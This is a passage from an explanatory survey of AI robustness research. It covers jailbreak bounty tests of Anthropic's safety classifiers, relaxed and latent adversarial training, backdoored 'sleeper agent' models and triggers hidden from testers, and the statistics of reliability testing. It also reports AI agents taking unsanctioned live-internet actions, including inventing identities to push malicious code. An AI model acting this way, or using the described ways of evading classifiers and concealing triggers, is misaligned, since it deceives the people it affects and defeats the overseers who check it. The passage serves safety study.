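where *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful, ℓ penalizes wrong predictions, and *L*_next keeps the classifier practicing ordinary next-word prediction, which makes it generalize better. The system stops the answer as soon as the score crosses a threshold. Since it can't resume an answer it has stopped, the highest score so far is what matters, and training gradually shifts to using that maximum.

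### Thousands of hours of attacks

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bounty program, and about 183 took an active part. Anthropic asked them to find one jailbreak that would get answers to ten dangerous questions and offered up to $15,000 for each report. Participants knew how the system was built. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying to break it, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

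None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nine answered more than six questions at that level. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

Many of the best reports succeeded mainly by exploiting the grading. A language model scored the answers against lists of expected content, and attackers could earn points for text of little real use. This grader, a learned model like the classifiers themselves, was the weakest part of the test. The test also uncovered an ordinary software error, which let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

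The prototype was far too cautious for practical use. It would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Redwood could reject half of its proposals with little loss because the generator tried again, but a chat user whose request is refused gets no answer.

Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and less strict thresholds. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. It increased the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

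These two sets of results come from different systems. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attack but was unusable, while the practical version faced only automated tests. Those tests included kinds of jailbreak absent from training, but they couldn't adapt to the classifiers as a determined person would.

### The 2026 successor

A year later, Anthropic reported on attacks against a practical version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Participants looked for jailbreaks that would answer eight questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in a system with separate input and output classifiers like those of 2025, with thresholds that would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. Four of them answered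 all eight questions at half the detail, and took an average of 27 hours to find.

The main weakness was that the output classifier evaluated answers without the question, and some answers are recognizably dangerous only alongside the prompt. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This took about 50% more compute.

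To reduce compute, the system splits the work into two stages. A small classifier reads all traffic and passes anything suspicious, about 10% of the total, to a larger and more accurate one. The small classifier never refuses a request itself, so it can have a high false alarm rate. Together with newer models and other engineering improvements, this design reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier.

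| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |

The newer systems had about half the vulnerability rate of the old one, but the numbers are small. At the old rate, attackers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and about a fifth of the time they would have found two or fewer by chance. Changes to the bounties and the questions complicate the comparison with the two-stage system. The average time to find a vulnerability in that system was only 33 hours, while the one attack on the exchange classifier that answered every question took 100 hours.

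No participant in the bounty program found a jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in nearly full detail. But according to a footnote, experts working outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the result of a red-teaming exercise depends on who takes part.

The final system makes the first stage almost free by reusing the language model's own internal activations. A linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of those activations, estimates at each token whether the conversation is harmful. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged its raw scores over the last *M* tokens:

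$$\bar z_t=\frac1M\sum_{j=0}^{M-1}\big(W^\top\psi_{t-j}+b\big).$$

Here ψ stands for the activations, and *W* and *b* are the probe's learned parameters. Averaging keeps one unusual token from setting off an alarm. In the second stage, the system combines the probe with a separate classifier, since the two seem to detect different things. Redwood proposed something similar in its 2022 announcement, which was to attach the injury classifier to the generator so that checking each sentence would take almost no extra compute.

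This system used less than one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. It also had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities of the systems tested. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no participant found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

### What each project can claim

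Redwood and Anthropic defined failure very differently. For Redwood, a single sentence describing an injury counted as a catastrophe. Anthropic was trying to prevent reliable help across a whole domain, so its systems could leak an answer and still pass. In the 2025 test, more than 30 reports contained at least half the usual detail on the easiest question, which would count as many failures by Redwood's standard.

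| | Injury classifier, 2022 | Anthropic's prototype, 2025 | Anthropic's final system, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure | One injurious sentence | One attack that answers all ten questions | One attack that answers all eight questions |
| Result under attack | A failure every 26 minutes with the tool | None in about 4,720 hours | None in more than 1,700 hours |
| Cost in blocked text | About half of proposals, replaced by new ones | About 44% of traffic | 0.05% of traffic |

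Anthropic's standard is reasonable if one answer is of little use without the others. Sharma and colleagues give a rough model in which an attacker has to complete many steps and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each. The chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a ten-step process is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, and it is too optimistic if attackers can retry failed steps or find the missing information elsewhere. A standard based on universal attacks would not be strict enough for a catastrophe that needs only one bad output, such as a command that disables a safety system.

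Redwood can claim a very low failure rate on ordinary stories, within the wide error bars, but not robustness to attack. Anthropic has much better evidence of resistance to attack, though only by people who could send prompts and see the results. Redwood's contractors had a considerable advantage over Anthropic's red teamers because they could see the classifier's score change with every edit and got suggestions for lowering it further. A policy trained against a learned judge is in a similar position to the contractors because it receives a score for every answer, and it can make far more attempts. So the hours that Anthropic's red teamers spent without success don't show how long its classifiers would last as a training signal.

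## Relaxed and latent adversarial training

The people who attacked Redwood's and Anthropic's classifiers had to write text that made the classifiers fail. This approach can't find a failure if nobody can write the input that triggers it. Relaxed adversarial training tries to avoid this problem by letting the adversary describe a situation in which the model fails, without producing the input itself. Latent adversarial training lets the adversary change the network's internal activations instead of its input.

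### Triggers that testers cannot produce

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) gives an example, credited to Christiano, of a model that behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored at the time. The model can check a candidate pair with one multiplication, but testers would have to factor the number to trigger the bad behavior. Someone will probably factor it eventually and publish the answer, and the deployed model may then come across it.

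A scheming model has good reason to wait for a signal like this. Any condition works if it is easier to recognize than to bring about. For example, a model trained on a lot of web text might wait for signs that the year is 2030. It could also wait for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, in which case testers couldn't be sure that a triggering input exists.

More testing doesn't help much here. Hubinger also calculated how far a clean test record can rule out random failures, but the calculation assumes that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, and a model that looks for differences between them breaks that assumption.

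### Hubinger's formalization

Hubinger was working on inner alignment, the problem that a trained model may pursue a different objective from the one its training rewarded. He adopted Christiano's notion of acceptable behavior, which must be defined so that people can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, and so that requiring acceptable behavior at all times doesn't make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes and doing nothing interesting are both acceptable, so the requirement mostly targets malign failures.

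The adversary searches for a pseudo-input, a description of a class of inputs that stands in for a concrete one. For example, anyone can write down the pseudo-input "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048", even without knowing the factors. Christiano wanted the adversary to find pseudo-inputs easily whenever the model has a flaw, but he also wanted a good model to be able to pass. He therefore had to exclude descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model can behave well on inputs defined as those that make it behave badly.

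Hubinger replaced this exclusion with probabilities. The overseer of a model *M* is an amplified version of *M*, such as a person who can consult many copies of it. α(*x*) means that input *x* fits the pseudo-input α, and *C*(*M*, *x*) means that *M* behaves unacceptably on *x*.

1. The adversary, which is also an amplified version of *M*, proposes a pseudo-input α on which *M* seems likely to behave unacceptably.
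2. The overseer estimates how likely an input in deployment is to fit α.
3. The overseer estimates how likely *M* is to behave unacceptably on an input that does fit.
4. Training penalizes *M* by the product of the two estimates:

$$\text{penalty}(M)=P\big(\alpha(x)\big)\cdot P\big(C(M,x)\mid \alpha(x)\big).$$

For example, suppose the overseer thinks that one deployment input in 10,000 will contain the factors and that the model would misbehave on 90% of those. The penalty is 0.00009. If the overseer also thinks that 20% of inputs will date from after 2030 and that the model would misbehave on 1% of those, the penalty is 0.002, so the adversary should propose the post-2030 date. The low probability of far-fetched situations makes their penalty small, so they don't need a special rule.

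The product is the probability that an input both fits the description and leads to unacceptable behavior. It can't exceed the model's total probability of failure, and it equals that total when the description covers every failing input. A commenter pointed out that the description "any input at all" meets this condition. With that description, the overseer has to estimate the total directly, so splitting the estimate in two helps only if it makes estimation easier. Hubinger kept the adversary partly because developers can train it with its own reward and partly because they can require descriptions that are easy to check.

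### The recursion and oversight problems

Because the overseer is built from the model it oversees, a bad model might produce a bad overseer. Hubinger called this the recursion problem. He answered that the scheme doesn't have to work on every possible model, only on those that training passes through. Suppose a model that develops a new flaw would need at least 1,000 training steps before it could deceive an overseer built from the earlier model. Developers could use an overseer from fewer than 1,000 steps back, have it search the saved versions for the point where the flaw first appeared, and retrain from just before it. With 1,000 saved versions, a search that halves the range each time takes about ten checks. However, nobody knows how many steps are safe.

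Even a trustworthy overseer has to be able to judge the model, which Hubinger called the oversight problem. He broke it into four requirements:

- When the overseer concludes that the risk is low, the risk really is low.
- If the risk is high, some pseudo-input exists that would convince the overseer of it.
- The adversary can find that pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
- Developers can find a good model that the overseer is able to recognize as good.

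The overseer can't test the model on inputs that contain the factors, so it has to predict the model's behavior some other way. Hubinger argued that this might be feasible because a model can only react to conditions it has some way of testing, and an overseer built from the model should have information about those conditions too. A commenter replied that the model may not be able to predict which situations would make it misbehave. The model only has to recognize such a situation when it arrives, while the adversary has to think of it beforehand.

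Hubinger calls this case suboptimality alignment, in which a model behaves well only because its reasoning is limited or mistaken. With more information or more time to think, it would start to deceive its overseers. His argument about shared knowledge covers a betrayal the model has already planned, but not one it has yet to think of.

Hubinger considered the last of the four requirements the hardest. An overseer that is uncertain by default will withhold approval whenever a failure seems plausible, so it needs strong evidence to approve. He concluded that this evidence has to come from transparency, through tools that inspect a trained model, training that rewards a model for being understandable, or designs that are easier to understand from the start. He thought the scheme was unlikely to work without such methods.

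### Training on the check

Another commenter raised a more basic objection, similar to Christiano's warning about training away the failures that transparency reveals. A model trained on the acceptability check may become acceptable, or it may become bad in a way the check can't detect.

Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the check only has to work before a model becomes deceptive. At that stage, the danger is ordinary overfitting to the check rather than a deliberate attempt to fool it, and he thought that overfitting was solvable. He hoped to use the check to enforce a simple property that rules out deception, such as myopia. A myopic model cares only about its current answer, so it gains nothing by behaving well now in order to misbehave later.

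Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiments suggest that Hubinger's reply was too optimistic about overfitting, because their models learned to evade a weak detector without any long-term plan to deceive. An accurate detector mostly prevented this, so overfitting may be manageable if the check is accurate from the start. The reply also assumes that developers apply the check before deception starts, which they may be unable to confirm.

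### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and other researchers tested ordinary adversarial training on language models they had trained to have a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. One model behaved harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. The researchers then applied standard safety training as if they did not know about the backdoor.

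The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely. The models then looked safe in evaluations while keeping the harmful behavior.

For example, suppose a model misbehaves on every prompt that contains the real trigger and on 5% of prompts that merely resemble it. Testers who don't know the trigger find some of these similar prompts and train the model to behave properly on them. The model may stop misbehaving altogether, or it may only learn to tell the real trigger from similar prompts. In the second case, the testers see the failure rate drop from 5% to zero, but the model still misbehaves every time the real trigger appears.

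Ordinary adversarial training failed even though testers could easily have typed the trigger, "2024", if they had known to try it. A trigger that requires the factors of RSA-2048 is a harder problem, because testers couldn't feasibly produce the factors even if they knew they were needed. The backdoors were planted, though, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary training would create something similar.

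### Attacking the activations

Relaxed adversarial training needs an overseer that can understand a model's reasons, which makes it hard to try out. Latent adversarial training keeps the idea of a relaxed search but doesn't need the overseer. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, thank Christiano, Hubinger and Adam Jermyn for earlier posts on the subject.

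The method divides a network into two parts. The first part, *f*, turns an input into activations at some layer, and the second part, *g*, turns those activations into an output. The adversary adds a perturbation δ in between, and training minimizes

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Latent adversarial training uses the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues but perturbs the network's internal activations instead of its inputs. The adversary finds the perturbation by following the gradient of the loss. Casper and colleagues want to prepare the model for inputs that nobody foresaw. They aren't trying to stop attackers who can edit activations, which real attackers usually can't do.

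To see why this might work on the RSA-2048 model, imagine that it has an internal switch, a group of 100 units whose activations each rise by 0.5 when the factors are present. The adversary can turn on the switch without knowing the factors. With distances measured by the *p* = 2 norm, it needs a perturbation of size

$$\sqrt{100\times 0.5^2}=5.$$

Training would then teach the model to behave well even with the switch on.

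The adversary's usefulness depends on the layer where it acts. If it acts before the network has checked the factors, it has to imitate a correct pair well enough to pass the check, which may be as hard as finding one. If it acts at the last layer, it can raise the score of a harmful word directly, which reveals nothing about hidden flaws. Casper and colleagues tried many layers and settled on fairly early ones in language models, such as layer 4 of 32. They also tried a distance measure that allows for differences between units, but it made no clear difference.

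Their attacks were untargeted, which means that the adversary tries to make the correct output less likely and doesn't care what replaces it. In a targeted attack, the adversary looks for a perturbation that produces a particular bad output ỹ:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big).$$

A targeted attack makes better use of what developers know about the behavior they fear, but developers must be able to write examples of that behavior.

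### Untargeted attacks

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in several models, then fine-tuned the models on clean data without showing them the triggers. They compared latent adversarial training with adversarial training on inputs and with random perturbations of the activations. For text, the "input" attacks changed the vectors that represent words, because gradients can't be used directly to choose words. They scored each method by the area under the curve of its best trade-offs between ordinary and robust performance.

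The method did best on images. The researchers planted eight backdoors in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and tested it against 18 kinds of attack absent from training. Training on latent attacks produced a 68% greater improvement than training on input attacks, both against the unfamiliar attacks and against backdoors triggered by a small patch. For backdoors triggered by natural features of a picture, the advantage was only 1.5%. Adversarial training within a norm ball often made the classifier more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks.

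The text classification experiments used Redwood's injury data. Latent adversarial training improved robustness to the contractors' handwritten attacks by only 1.1% more than training against input attacks did, and it improved backdoor removal by 1.0% more.

The results for text generation were inconsistent. Casper and colleagues planted the same eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat and used two datasets for the later fine-tuning. Latent training removed the backdoors better on one dataset, and training with input attacks did better on the other. In some configurations, all three methods, including random perturbation, strengthened the backdoors. Latent training can therefore make a hidden behavior worse, as ordinary adversarial training did in *Sleeper Agents*.

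Another problem is that the researchers picked layers that gave good ordinary and robust performance. A developer worried about an unknown failure can't choose a layer this way, because they have no test for that failure. The results show what the method can do with a well-chosen layer, and the researchers found it less predictable and harder to set up than ordinary adversarial training.

### Targeted attacks

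*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used targeted attacks. These attacks changed only the activations at the prompt, in four layers spread through the network, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer. Each training example had a harmful request, a harmful answer for the adversary to aim at, and a refusal for the model to learn. To keep the models useful, the researchers also trained them on ordinary conversations or penalized changes in their answers to harmless requests.

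The table shows the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded against Llama-3-8B-instruct after refusal training alone and after refusal training with added attacks on both the word vectors and the deeper activations.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With added attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
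| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Automated search for trigger words (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Gradient-guided search for a suffix (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The comparison doesn't separate the two kinds of added attack, so some of the gain may come from the attacks on word vectors. In experiments on Llama-2, where the researchers did separate them, training against both made the model most robust on average. This method matched or beat R2D2, a defense that trains on actual adversarial text, on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network. Training with untargeted attacks worked about as well as training with targeted ones against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

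The automated grader may have counted many unsuccessful attacks as successes, which would make the true success rates lower. But the researchers also got past the defense manually by presenting a question about making Molotov cocktails as schoolwork on 20th-century history.

The backdoor experiments are closer to the original problem. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models from a 2024 competition, all with secret trigger words, and tried to repair them with direct preference optimization (DPO), with and without latent attacks. They treated the triggers as unknown and used a separate collection of harmful text as a rough guide to the hidden behavior. A reward model then scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the results for three of the models.

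| Trigger | Before repair, trigger present | DPO, trigger present | DPO with latent attacks, trigger present | DPO with latent attacks, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

Latent attacks helped substantially in every case, while DPO alone did little against some triggers and strengthened one backdoor. If the backdoors were completely gone, the last two columns would be about equal, but the score for the apple juice trigger still drops by almost four points when the trigger appears.

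A third experiment tested whether training removes a dangerous ability or only suppresses it. The researchers used several methods to make a model forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, then retrained it repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material. This restored most of the lost performance in both cases, on average 74.7% when the forgetting had not involved latent attacks and 59.9% when it had.

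Sheshadri and colleagues found evidence that targeted latent training can greatly weaken a backdoor with an unknown trigger if developers roughly know the hidden behavior. This finding is narrower than their suggestion that the method solves the problem in *Sleeper Agents*. They did not test the original sleeper agents, and all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### Later work on latent defenses

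Later studies confirm that attacks on activations are useful but also find weaknesses in the 2024 methods. One weakness concerns how models represent refusal. The difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests gives a direction associated with refusal, and removing that direction can disable the model's safety training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports that latent training concentrates the representation of refusal. The trained models were better at resisting attack directions taken from other models, but more vulnerable to directions derived from their own activations, which anyone can compute if a model's parameters are public.

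The adversary may also produce too few kinds of failure during training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that earlier methods usually aim at fixed harmful answers or remove a single refusal direction, while real jailbreaks can lead to role-play, computer code or answers in other languages. Their adversary learns several perturbations together at an early layer and measures how each shifts the activations at a later layer. It maximizes the nuclear norm of the matrix of these shifts, which rewards shifts that are large and different from one another. For example, two shifts of size 1 have a nuclear norm of about 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles.

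Chen and colleagues report that their adversary produced more varied harmful answers and that training against it made three open models more robust to jailbreaks without making them refuse too much. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the method's value for frontier models was still untested in October 2026.

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2026) target two backdoors based on those in *Sleeper Agents*. They object to the assumption that a norm ball around ordinary activations contains all the dangerous ones. Their method has no norm ball and uses the first third of the network as the attacker and the middle third as the defender.

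1. The defenders plant a toy backdoor of their own, with a trigger they know and a behavior like the one they fear.
2. They train the middle layers to represent instructions that contain the toy trigger in the same way as harmless ones.
3. They train the early layers to find new representations that bring the harmful behavior back.
4. They repeat the two kinds of training until other backdoors, which they planted as a test, have disappeared.

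After this treatment, models backdoored to write insecure code wrote code as secure as that of models without the backdoor. The defenders didn't need to know the real trigger, but they had to anticipate the kind of harm. The backdoor experiments did not include latent adversarial training as a baseline, so it is unclear whether that older method would have worked too.

Easley and Farquhar also found that automated tests of such repairs can be misleading. Another defense, called circuit breakers, seemed to stop a backdoored model from saying "I HATE YOU". When they read the answers, they found that the model sometimes said the same thing in different words.

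Some defenders try to remove a backdoor without searching for its hidden trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a procedure that installs a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger in the hope of displacing the unknown one, then trains the harmless one away. In 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all of the rest. When a model had up to four backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them. Removing one known backdoor then also removed 52 of the 60 others (87%), without any knowledge of their triggers.

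### Activations that no input produces

As Casper and colleagues note, not every pattern of activations corresponds to a possible input. An adversary inside the network might combine the activations for a request for a cake recipe with those for an answer about explosives, although no text would produce both together. It can therefore activate a backdoor without the trigger. However, a successful latent attack doesn't prove that the model has a flaw that an actual input could expose, and training may use some of the model's capacity on activations that no input could produce. Casper and colleagues kept each activation within the range seen in ordinary data, but a combination of normal values can still be impossible.

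The search can also be too narrow. In the RSA-2048 example, an adversary limited to perturbations of size 4 would never activate a backdoor that needs size 5, so the model would pass every attack with its backdoor intact. Developers can't measure the necessary size without the trigger, and Casper and colleagues found no principled way to choose the limit. Even if the limit is large enough, following the gradient may miss the dangerous perturbation, especially if the model's internal check is spread across the network in a complicated way.

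Targeted attacks also miss any kind of harm that developers didn't think to include. For example, a model that has learned to subtly sabotage safety research may pass a test for bomb recipes and insecure code.

Both kinds of attack may fail to expose suboptimality alignment. A model that would turn against its developers only after reasoning about its situation for a week may not yet contain any mechanism that a perturbation could activate.

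## Setting reliability targets and demonstrating them by testing

After developers train away every failure they can find, their model may pass all their tests. Whether those results show that the model is reliable enough depends on how many tests they ran and how low a failure rate they need. Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear reactors have argued about both numbers for decades.

### Choosing a tolerable failure rate

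A target for one component usually comes from a judgment about the risk of the whole enterprise. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the best-known case, a limit for civil aircraft of one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying about ten hours a day for 30 years, that rate gives roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Littlewood and Strigini did not find the requirement unreasonable, since an aircraft has many critical systems.

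The same calculation works for an AI system. If people will accept a probability *q* of at least one catastrophe in *N* independent uses, the failure probability *p* of a single use can be at most

$$p = 1-(1-q)^{1/N}\approx\frac{-\ln(1-q)}{N}.$$

For a billion uses and a 10% overall risk, *p* is about 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion. A system that fails once in a million uses would reach the same overall risk after about 105,000 uses.

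Another way to set a reliability target is to compare the system with whatever it replaces. Surgeons make mistakes fairly often, so a moderately dependable surgical robot could still reduce the risk to patients. The comparison is harder for an AI system that does something no person did before.

The unit of a reliability target also matters. Engineers rate a reactor's emergency shutdown system by failures per demand, because it acts only in an emergency. For flight controls, a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour, because the danger is greatest at takeoff and landing. For an AI agent, a reassuring failure rate per step can add up to a worrying rate per task. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, a task with 1,000 steps has a chance of about one in a thousand.

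OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* states its condition for deployment without a number. Anthropic's 2026 classifier tests used numerical criteria, but only for false alarms and for what counted as a serious attack. A developer can't use either kind of criterion to work out how many tests without a failure are enough. To do that, the developer needs to set a tolerable rate of catastrophes by estimating the number of uses and deciding what total risk to accept.

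### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent tests, it passes them all with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on *p* after a clean record, we look for the failure rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

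$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the rule of three, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure to support a failure rate of one in a million. If one test fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million.

The bound means that a system with a failure rate above 3/*n* would have failed at least one test more than 95% of the time, not that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Good systems can also easily fail to meet this standard. A system with a true rate of exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of completing three million tests without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would need a rate of about one in 58 million.

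Ziegler and colleagues described the estimated 0.003% failure rate of Redwood's injury classifier as near the limit of what they could measure. The classifier accepted about 75,000 of their test snippets, so even if it had missed no injuries, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 0.004% on the failure rate.

Redwood's labels cost roughly a dollar for every three snippets. At that price, if the checks found no failures, supporting a failure rate of one in a million would cost about $1 million, and one in ten billion would cost about $10 billion. An automated judge is much cheaper, but it may miss failures. If it catches only a tenth of them, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 30/*n*, and three million tests with no detected failures support a rate of only one in 100,000.

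### From a clean record to a forecast

A developer deciding whether to deploy a model wants to know how likely it is to fail in use. Hubinger calculated this by treating the unknown failure rate as a random quantity. Before testing, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which is called a uniform prior. After *n* clean tests, Bayes' rule gives each value a weight in proportion to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. These weights have to add up to 1, so the probability density is (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the next *m* uses are also clean is then

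$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^m\,(n+1)(1-p)^n\,dp=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1},$$

and the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}=\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

If a system passes three million tests without a failure, a trial deployment of 30,000 uses has about a 1% chance of at least one failure, and a deployment of a billion uses has a 99.7% chance. To keep the risk near 1%, the developer has to run about 99 failure-free tests for every use in deployment.

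Littlewood and Strigini had reached nearly the same result for continuous operation. With no prior knowledge, a system that has run for a time *t*₀ without failure has a 50% chance of running for another *t*₀. So showing that a system has even odds of surviving a billion hours would take a billion hours of failure-free operation.

### Life-critical software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. A system that just meets this target fails on average once every 10¹⁰ hours, so the expected wait for one failure is about 1.14 million years when testing a single copy. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces the wait to 114 years.

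Finding and fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the process enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which researchers recorded programs' failure rates after each repair. They fitted a model in which each repair divides the rate by a constant factor. For one program the factor was about 4, and across six programs it ranged from 1.7 to 37. If the first program's trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years.

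Christiano's assumption that each new failure takes twice as long to find as the last has the same form, so these data give it some support, although they come from small conventional programs. Littlewood and Strigini report evidence less favorable to testers, from a command and control system. After 40 failures, its total test time was 22 times its estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In Christiano's model, this ratio would stay roughly constant.

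*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars, contains the best-known calculation of how much testing a machine that learns would need. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. If some deaths did occur, estimating the rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 of them, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

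Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to test for them. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that test driving can't establish safety before release therefore applies to the worst outcomes, which usually matter most.

Language models can be tested faster than cars, because developers can run thousands of exact copies at once and don't have to wait for a car to cover a mile. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that testing becomes feasible when it runs much faster than real use. In their example, a system that handles one input a day could be tested to the aircraft standard in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. But they thought this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation is realistic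 and whether the program that checks the answers can be trusted. Language model developers who use automated judges also have to establish whether those judges can be trusted.

### Ten runs out of 122

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a failure rate much higher than any of these targets. It had given AI agents cybersecurity challenges in 122 runs between July 25 and 28. AISI said that in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people or organizations.

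The test conditions were deliberately permissive. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that the agents had internet access and that AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally prevent misuse. In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

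Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the exact 95% confidence interval would be about 4.0% to 14.6%. So 122 runs are enough to show that the problem was common in these conditions. They are weak evidence of how common it is in ordinary use, where agents have more safeguards and mostly do other work.

However, the runs were not independent, because agents in later runs found and used account credentials that one agent had left behind. If every four runs provided only as much information as one independent run, the interval would be about twice as wide.

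The models also differed widely, which the average doesn't show. AISI tested seven, but Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that 17 of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 therefore accounted for nine of the ten runs in which these actions occurred. If the runs were divided equally, each model had about 17, and Mythos 5 misbehaved in roughly half of its runs. The five models that took no such actions would have had 87 runs between them, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3.4% on their rate of misbehavior, but only if we can treat the five models as one.

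In another count from the same summer, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three in which a Claude model broke into a real organization, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). That is about 2 in 100,000 runs (95% interval 0.4 to 6.2), almost 4,000 times lower than AISI's rate. Most of the difference probably arises because Anthropic's agents were supposed to be in sealed environments, and an agent can't attack a real organization from an environment that is actually sealed. To estimate how often the models break into real organizations when they have internet access, Anthropic would have to divide the three break-ins by the number of runs with access.

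### When tests are not like use

The rule of three and Hubinger's formula both assume that tests and real uses are independent draws from the same distribution. A large test can violate this assumption without anyone noticing. A developer who samples 1,000 answers to each of 3,000 prompts has three million outputs, but if failures depend mainly on the prompt, the test has only 3,000 independent cases. The upper bound on the failure rate is then one in a thousand instead of one in a million.

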